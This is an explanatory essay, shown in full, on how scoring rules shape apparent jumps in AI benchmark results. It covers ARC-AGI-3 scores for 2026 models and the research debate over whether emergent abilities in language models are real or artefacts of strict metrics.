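| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 22% to 25% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total rise is 92 points. Replacing the model first adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. In the opposite order, the harness adds 15 to 18 points and the model adds 75 to 78. The better model therefore accounts for 60% to 84% of the rise, depending on the order. No single figure is correct, because a stronger model gained more from having a memory. The estimate for Sol assumes that OpenAI's harness and ARC Prize's adapter work similarly.

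The scoring rule was the same for both models, so it can't have caused the difference between them, but it did make the early scores look flatter. Squaring had a limited effect. Because of the cutoff, removing the square could multiply a score by at most five, which would lift GPT-5.5 from 0.43% to no more than about 2%. The weighting of levels obscured more, because very different models could get the same low score. In six-level games, a model would score 0.43% if it finished only the first level of every game, using 3.3 times the human number of actions. It would get the same score if it finished the first level of one game in eleven at the human pace and no other levels.

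Counting finished games avoids both the squaring and the weighting. Before July, no leading model in ARC Prize's official tests had finished a game. Sol finished one of the 25 public games, and Opus 5 finished five that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The share of public games that at least one model had finished in these tests rose from 0% to 4% and then 24%. This is close to the two models' scores of 7.8% and 30.2%, so the summer's climb was not an artefact of squaring. However, a count of finished games also has a floor effect, because it gives no partial credit. The more general argument that scoring rules create jumps arose several years earlier, with smaller models.

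Part of the model's contribution may also be specific to this benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no direct evidence that it did. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3 and tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It worked out the rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

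Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one unusual game is weak evidence, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. ARC Prize suspects something similar happened with its older tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although neither the colours nor the benchmark's name appeared in the prompt.

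### Grasping a game or failing it

In Astra's replays, with the adapter and at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could finish the games. ARC Prize now describes a "more binary-like pattern" among leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as a person once they have worked out how a game works.

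In an earlier forum post, momom2 overstated the severity of the scoring rule by calling the score "close to a binary metric" that punishes anything below human level. The rule gives 44% for one and a half times the human number of actions. But if models usually either grasp a game or fail it, intermediate scores are rare, and a gentler formula would have changed the results little. The cutoff makes this pattern look somewhat sharper than it is, because a level that a model would have finished with six times the baseline number of actions counts as a failure. The cutoff can't fully explain the pattern, since the data still include levels finished with two to five times the baseline.

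Sol doesn't quite fit the pattern. ARC Prize, quoted by Alberto, reported that Sol almost always identified a game's core mechanics but failed at planning when the solution required a longer chain of reasoning. A model can evidently understand most of a game and still score close to zero on it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often noticed what a single action did without forming a correct picture of the whole game. The scores of 0.4% and 7.8% therefore reflected a sequence of partial abilities, each useful but worth few points until the others were in place.

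The games also probably vary less in difficulty than the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. ARC Prize removed games that fewer than two people in the test group could finish, which set an upper limit on difficulty that Humanity's Last Exam lacked. It also aimed to exclude levels that random play would beat more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leeway for opening levels. A narrower range of difficulty would help explain why scores on ARC-AGI-3 move so quickly from the floor to the ceiling.

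Scores for models released since July fit this account. ARC Prize lists 19 ARC-AGI-3 results between 9 July and 20 November. Ten are about 10% or lower, six are above 96%, and only three lie in between. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 81.7% and 83.9%, but score 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't show which harness each result used, so some of the gap may come from differences in memory features.

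ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The results in the standard harness suggest more gradual progress. Measured in log-odds, Astra's gain over Opus 5 was no larger than Opus 5's gain over Sol or Sol's gain over Opus 4.8. The adapter results look more like a step, but no earlier model has an official score under those conditions, and 99.9% is too close to the ceiling to show how large the step was. The evidence best supports the conclusion that models improved extremely fast at this kind of task between spring and September 2026, and that Astra's gain was the latest of several large ones. Within eleven weeks of Astra's release, five more models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had passed 96%.

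## Emergent abilities and the argument that the scoring creates the jump

In 2022, the argument about sudden jumps was about model size. On some tasks, small language models scored no better than chance, models several times larger did no better, but an even larger one scored well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called abilities that appeared this way emergent and unpredictable. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that the models had been improving gradually and that strict scoring had hidden the improvement. The models in these experiments are long obsolete, but FrontierMath and many other current benchmarks still use the same kind of scoring.

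### The 2022 evidence

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a chart of score against model size, the line stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. They argue that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Arithmetic was the best-known example. On a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google's LaMDA did so until it had 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, cites scores on three-digit addition alone of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

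Floor effects can also mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was unsuited to the task. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes they had suggested.

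The size at which an ability appeared also varied between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, but LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain the difference.

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, the large collection of tasks that researchers built after models had mastered SuperGLUE. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. The BIG-bench researchers called this breakthrough behaviour and measured it with a formula:

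breakthrough score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

The breakthrough score is the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the square root of the median squared step, where a step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The breakthrough score is negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared step is 100 and the breakthrough score is 85/10, or 8.5. Four scores that rose in equal steps would give 3.

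The formula is very sensitive to floor effects. If the four models scored 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 81.5%, the breakthrough score would be 162, because two of the three steps are tiny. A high breakthrough score could mean the largest model made a real leap, or only that the test was too hard to measure the smaller models.

The BIG-bench researchers observed that breakthroughs tended to occur on tasks that had several steps or components, or that were scored with brittle metrics, which give no credit for a near miss. Both observations suggest that the scoring played a part. But when Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks into types by hand, they found no clear trend. The types with the highest share of emergent tasks included analogical reasoning and emotional understanding, while arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share. On many of the tasks labelled "multi-step", no model had yet done better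 than chance, so any breakthrough on them had not yet happened.

### From smooth errors to a sharp score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from a well-established regularity. As models grow, their average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size. They assume that the same holds for the tokens of a correct answer:

loss per token = (N / c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant, and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives the correct token, so p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

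Suppose the answer is L tokens long and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A more lenient measure is edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Ignoring additions and deletions, the expected number is

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

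The exact-match score is p raised to the number of tokens in the answer, while edit distance changes linearly with p. The table shows both for a ten-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, errors fall by two per answer and the exact-match score rises by 3 points. Between the last two rows, errors fall by about one per answer and the score rises by 56 points. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 4 points. Epoch AI's ten-step calculation for FrontierMath uses the same multiplication, with reasoning steps in place of tokens.

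The effect grows with the length of the answer. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.9, a model gets 59% of five-token answers right, 12% of twenty-token answers and 0.5% of fifty-token answers. A model family can therefore look competent on short answers and incapable on long ones, even though its per-token accuracy is the same.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because the model makes only one choice. It usually gets full credit if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

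This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. The average score jumps only if many questions go from wrong to right at about the same model size, which requires the questions to be similar in difficulty.

### Successes too rare to register

The second cause Schaeffer and colleagues give is that small tests have too few items to measure very low accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 items. The test would need about 3,000 items for the model to have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

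All-or-nothing scoring makes this problem much worse. In the ten-token example, a model that gets half its tokens right has a true accuracy of 0.1%, while one that gets 30% right has a true accuracy of 0.0006%. Both models would probably score zero on a 100-item test, although the first is much better.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" gives a shortage of large models to test as a third cause of apparent jumps. The GPT-3 models available for the study had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual rise between them looks abrupt on a chart with no points in between.

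In his 2023 reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that testing more model sizes might smooth the curve. But he argues that the flat stretch would remain, and that someone who had seen only that stretch could not have predicted the rise.

### Three experiments on scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave the four GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, the models improved gradually.

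"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether small models appeared to score zero because the test had too few questions to detect low accuracy. It kept exact-match scoring but added more questions, and every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

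Anyone could use OpenAI's models, but not the other model families with reported jumps, so the second experiment analysed published BIG-bench results. If models really gained abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. Using the breakthrough formula, the researchers found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics. Two of these, exact match and the usual multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

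The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would occur under them even if the choice of metric had no influence. Berti and colleagues also object that the analysis counted only breakthrough scores above 100, which excludes their example of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

A more direct check avoids both problems. BIG-bench includes LaMDA's outputs, so the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The check covered few tasks; Berti and colleagues count three.

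In the third experiment, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score stayed low before rising sharply. Networks that classify handwritten digits and characters showed similar jumps when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

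The vision experiment proves that a strict score can create a jump from smooth progress, but the claim that the jumps of 2022 arose this way depends on the first two experiments.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that BIG-bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show an apparent jump through noise alone. They count at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, although their paper puts the total at about a million.

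### How well the explanation fits

The GPT-3 addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% allow a rough, separate test of the argument that the scoring creates the jump. If each answer has three digits and errors on different digits are independent, the chance of getting a digit right is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%.

The model sizes are unevenly spaced, so the fair comparison is the gain per doubling of size. Exact match rose by about 6 points per doubling between the first two models and about 19 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling between the first two and about 13 between the last two. Scoring by digit removes the acceleration, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, though accuracy per digit still rose very fast.

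Berti and colleagues are less convinced by the charts, noting that the one with the extra test questions uses a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. This is true, but the formula p^L itself predicts a steep rise in exact match. The logarithmic axis shows that the smaller models scored above zero, which an ordinary axis would hide.

Their objection to edit distance is stronger. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Quanta Magazine illustrates the case for partial credit with 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. Edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness, because it treats 376 and 978 as equally far from 378. It does show whether a model is getting more digits right, which is enough to detect gradual improvement but not to measure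 how well the model understands addition.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the metric argument and found it incomplete. They used every metric BIG-bench offered, including some that give partial credit, to rescore three tasks that require a written answer, and the jumps remained. This may be partly because the partial-credit metrics are less gradual than they seem. One of them, BLEU, compares sequences of up to four words. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly but scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. Their simulations show that BLEU and a version of ROUGE, another partial-credit metric, drop sharply when errors become slightly more common. The simulations did not cover BLEURT, which Wei and colleagues also used.

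The assumption of independent errors is another weak point. If a model's errors cluster in the same few answers, more answers are completely correct than p^L predicts, and the exact-match score rises less steeply. The difference was large in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on chains of dependent software operations. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them separately, so independent errors would give a pass rate of about 35% on a chain of twenty. Its actual pass rate was 72.7%, which is what independent errors would give on a chain of about six.

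Some of that gap comes from the grading, which skips some of the earlier checks when a model attempts a whole chain. The rest is probably real competence. Multiplying success rates can therefore exaggerate how much of a jump the scoring explains, especially on long tasks. Multiplication was more accurate for GPT-3's short arithmetic answers, where accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length.

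Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusion to some of the reported abilities and say that models could still have other abilities that are truly emergent. A later review of research on the inner workings of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), supports this caution by concluding that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all.

### Smooth does not mean predictable

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes him saying about artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not establish this, because the researchers found a gradual measure after the jumps were known. A forecaster needs to have such a measure beforehand and to know that it predicts the strict score.

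Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jump height increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Someone who measures the height can anticipate success. But researchers often don't know which component skills a complex reasoning task requires until a model has solved it, so they don't know what to measure.

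The same accuracy per step, p, gives very different scores on tasks of different lengths. Even when the number of steps is known, a small error in p produces a larger error in the predicted score. On a ten-step task, p = 0.88 gives a score of 28% and p = 0.92 gives 43%.

Scores are easier to predict once they have left the floor, because a line cannot be fitted to a row of zeros. On the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues assume, the logarithm of −ln(accuracy) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of model size rises. A line through the first two GPT-3 addition scores, 1% and 8%, predicts about 71% for the model with 175 billion parameters, which scored 80%. Rounding in the two scores alone means the prediction could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%, but even 60% would be a large rise from 8%.

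Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates so low that they would usually be scored as zero. They let a model attempt each item until it had succeeded once or twice or had made 100,000 attempts, then divided successes by attempts. This can detect a success rate of 1 in 100,000 without adding items or changing what counts as correct. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted the same curve, and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. The table shows the predictions they built up item by item.

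| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first training mix | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second training mix | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.31% | 0.26% |

These predictions of very small numbers are impressive, and they confirm that models improve steadily while an ordinary test shows almost no improvement. But they extend only to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the fit, and that larger model was still near the floor on every task. Emoji Movie, which asks a model to name a film from a string of emoji, is the only one of the three tasks on the published part of Wei's list of emergent abilities. Its item-by-item prediction was the least accurate, about 19% too high. Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which improvement sped up with model size more than their curve allows.

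Results on multiple-choice tests have proved harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve such tests. For each question, they measured the correlation between models' results and the amount of computing used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. When they expressed that probability as a share of the total for all the answer options, the proportion of questions above 0.75 dropped to 40%.

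The wrong options cause the drop. A larger model may give more probability to the correct answer but even more to a wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict both. The usual multiple-choice grade tracked compute even less closely. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not make scores on these tests predictable.

Wei had made a similar point in his reply. His 2022 paper had found that the loss improved on six emergent tasks while the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but nobody had been able to use this to predict when those scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were "still unpredictable" because the 2023 paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will change abruptly, or when.

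### When only a correct answer is useful

Wei also argues that a gradual metric can measure the wrong thing. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues agree, so they kept the strict definition of success and increased the number of attempts.

A jump in a strict score can reflect a real change in usefulness even if the model's error rate fell smoothly. When a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its score on ten-step tasks rises from about 35% to 90%. A user who needs all ten steps to be right then has a tool that usually works instead of one that usually fails, which is a good reason to take strict scores seriously.

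*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes the same change in terms of task length. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model cannot correct its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 90% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy, the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Between the last two, the score on a benchmark of single steps would be nearly saturated and would rise by less than one point, while the length of task the model could complete would grow tenfold. Real agents can deviate from these figures, as *APIFlow-Bench* found, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself reports that accuracy per step is not constant on long tasks.

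Task length also has no upper limit, so it has no ceiling effect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that the length of task a model can manage grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by its error rate. If the error rate falls by the same factor every year, that length rises by the same factor, without a jump. The jump appears when someone cares about one particular length. As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%, success on a 70-step task rises from 0.06% to 49% and then 93%, while success on a 5-step task rises from 59% to 95% and then 99.5%. The same models would seem like a breakthrough to a user with 70-step tasks and a modest improvement to a user with 5-step tasks.

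Strict scoring of a single attempt can also understate how useful a model is. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 1,000 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. A programmer with a reliable automatic test can run the attempts and keep one that passes, so the model may be useful to them well before its score rises above the floor. The extra attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one is correct.

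## Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues made several jumps disappear by replacing a strict score with a gradual one. Other researchers have used gradual measures and still found thresholds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the suddenness as contested. The studies are hard to compare because some track performance against training loss, others against model size, and others over a single training run.

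### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. If loss determines ability, the two models should be about equally capable.

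The team trained three models from scratch, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. It saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions, six in English and six in Chinese. It also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. All the models had similar designs and learned from the same mixture of text.

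Models of different sizes got about the same score at the same loss. On eight of the question sets, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam question set C-Eval, the school mathematics problem set GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

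To find out whether the scoring had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two gradual measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was a Brier score that covers every option:

Brier score = average over questions of Σ (probability given to an option − target)²

The target is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. On both measures, the models did better than chance only once the loss had fallen below the threshold.

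The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that the models had not yet learned anything about the questions. Suppose the correct answers on a four-option test are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that always gives A 100% gets a Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second score is better, although neither model has used the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the chance level, and their models beat it only after the threshold.

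They make the same objection to the BIG-bench tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues removed the jumps by using the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest model beat chance on those tasks, so the smaller models' smooth improvement was not progress on the task. The calculation depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the score by the number of options.

Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. Du and colleagues used smooth measures only for the two multiple-choice exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match, so the flat stretch on that benchmark could still come from all-or-nothing scoring.

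The threshold has also had little independent testing. It appeared in three training runs by one team, which also found it on three BIG-bench tasks. The 28 smaller models never scored above chance on the four hard sets. Du and colleagues looked at two other model families, Pythia and LLaMA, but could not use either to check the threshold. The largest Pythia model did not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released copies from partway through training. The 2.2 figure would not apply to other models anyway, since loss depends on the training text and how the tokenizer splits it.

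### From loss to size and time

A threshold in loss need not look sudden on a chart of model size or time. With a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters:

loss = lowest possible loss + (N₀ / N)^α

N₀ and α are positive constants. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7 and α is 0.1. Reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 then takes a model 9 times as large, from 2.1 to 2.0 another factor of 18, and from 2.0 to 1.9 another factor of 58. If a developer's models grew tenfold every two years, these equal steps would take about 1.9, 2.5 and 3.5 years. A score that rose in proportion to the fall in loss would leave the floor at a definite moment but then rise ever more slowly.

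Conversely, if better data or a new training method lowers the loss quickly, a model can cross the threshold and move well past it between one release and the next.

### What a floor at chance level can hide

A gradual measure does not remove the floor of a multiple-choice test. If a model knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = 25% + 75% × k

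MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error near chance level is about 0.4 points. A model that knew 1% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 25.75%, which is about two standard errors above chance but hard to see on a chart. If it knew 5%, it would score 28.75%, which is easy to see. On C-Eval, which has 1,346 questions, a model would have to know about 3% of the answers to score two standard errors above chance. The floor could hide the very beginning of progress in the experiment by Du and colleagues, but probably not a long period of substantial improvement.

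An average score can also stay flat because larger models do worse on some questions and better on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern on tasks with reported jumps. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then recovered, while results on easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved steadily.

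Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and four models of increasing size score 30%, 40%, 35% and 60% on the easy ones and 30%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the hard ones. Their overall scores are then 30%, 30%, 30% and 45%. The jump at the end is real, but the overall score is flat before it only because the changes in the two groups cancel out. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict when the overall score would start to rise, which is impossible from the average alone.

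### Hundreds of copies of the same model

Charts of ability against model size usually show one training run per size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

One experiment trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The models then took a test with 40-digit numbers, which they could pass only if they had learned a method that also works on longer numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As size increased, accuracy for a single seed could either rise steadily or jump, depending on the seed.

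Suppose, for example, that a model scores 90% if its training run succeeds and 0% if it fails, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs at each size rises in equal steps, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. But a developer who trains only one model at each size, with independent runs, has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%. In most other cases, the score jumps up and then falls back at some larger size.

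Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' real models, the most common score rose abruptly at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of copies scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

Exact match could have created the two clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous error measure. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, and then averaged these values over the test:

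error = average over answers of (highest token loss in the answer)

Suppose an answer has 40 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, both the average loss and the highest loss are 0.01. If one of those probabilities drops to 1%, the average loss rises only to 0.12, but the highest loss rises to 4.6. The highest loss therefore reveals a single digit that is likely to make a sum wrong, and it changes continuously as the model's probabilities change.

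The copies still fell into two clusters. This is good evidence that they had learned different things, because a continuous measure has no cutoff that would split evenly spread models into two groups. However, the measure ignores improvement on the other 39 tokens, which arguably brings back some of the strictness.

One change was abrupt even across all the copies. Highly successful copies first appeared when the models went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two. (Attention heads are the components that relate tokens to one another.) Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a researcher who trained a single series of models would probably have put the threshold too high. Layers and heads come only in whole numbers, so nobody can test whether the change would look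 gradual at sizes in between.

### The experiment with language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture, and compared the results.

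| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU scores of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around or above 25% |

The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text had only one smooth peak, so the copies did not split into two groups in everything they learned. In some other mixtures, MMLU loss separated groups of weak models that had looked the same under accuracy, contrary to what the metric argument would suggest.

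However, the main jump was in following the answer format. Copies in the lower cluster did not give valid answers, while copies that scored 25% gave valid answers but chose no better than chance. The experiment shows that learning to answer multiple-choice questions can be nearly all-or-nothing, but not that models acquire knowledge of law or chemistry that way.

Format could also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but probably not all of it. They also tested reading comprehension with RACE, which likewise used multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, and scores on it improved from the start. They think the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it does not supply an article containing the answer, as RACE does.

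A third experiment tested whether small models learned English grammar or a shortcut when turning statements into questions. The shortcut is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which fails on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Copies of the three-layer model clustered around 70% accuracy. Each copy of the six-layer model applied one rule consistently, so most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

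The average over seeds can also jump. When the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favour the grammatical rule to 10%, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%. The chance of success can change quickly, so averaging over more copies would not turn every jump into a gradual rise.

### Word formation in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes within a single training run. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and repeated the run with five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but the words in the model's output changed more abruptly.

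The average length of correctly spelled words stayed at about 1.5 characters for a long time and then rose to about 2.5. The number of different misspelled words peaked near step 250 of 600 and then fell sharply, while the number of different correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400. Correct words also became more evenly spaced in the text. Hong and Hong conclude that the model went through a phase transition, a term from physics for a change such as water turning to vapour. They argue that the change can't be an artefact of the metric, because several continuous measures changed together.

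This conclusion is too strong, because the measures depend on an all-or-nothing rule. A word counts as correct only if it appears in the training text, so every letter must be right. If the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each letter right, it completes 13% of three-letter words. At 80%, it completes 51%. The study's standard way of generating text adds another threshold. The model always writes the most likely character, so a small change in probability can switch the output from one letter to another.

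The experiment does show that output can change abruptly even in a small model. It also shows that the loss curve can stay smooth during such a change, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

### Gradual change across 1,186 models

The broadest evidence for gradual improvement comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on thousands of models. Its second version alone covered 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

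In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) analysed 1,186 models with between 10 million and 180 billion parameters, using January 2024 data from an earlier version of the site. The six benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. They fitted a flexible curve to log score against log model size. They report no flat first stage followed by a sudden rise, and conclude that these abilities do not emerge suddenly.

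In the paper's detailed results, however, scores on MMLU did not increase until models reached about 1.3 billion parameters, which looks like the kind of flat stretch that Sun and colleagues say is missing. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell, rose, and ended lower than they began. Above about 7 billion parameters, several curves rose and fell unpredictably. Sun and colleagues also say that their findings do not necessarily refute emergent abilities altogether.

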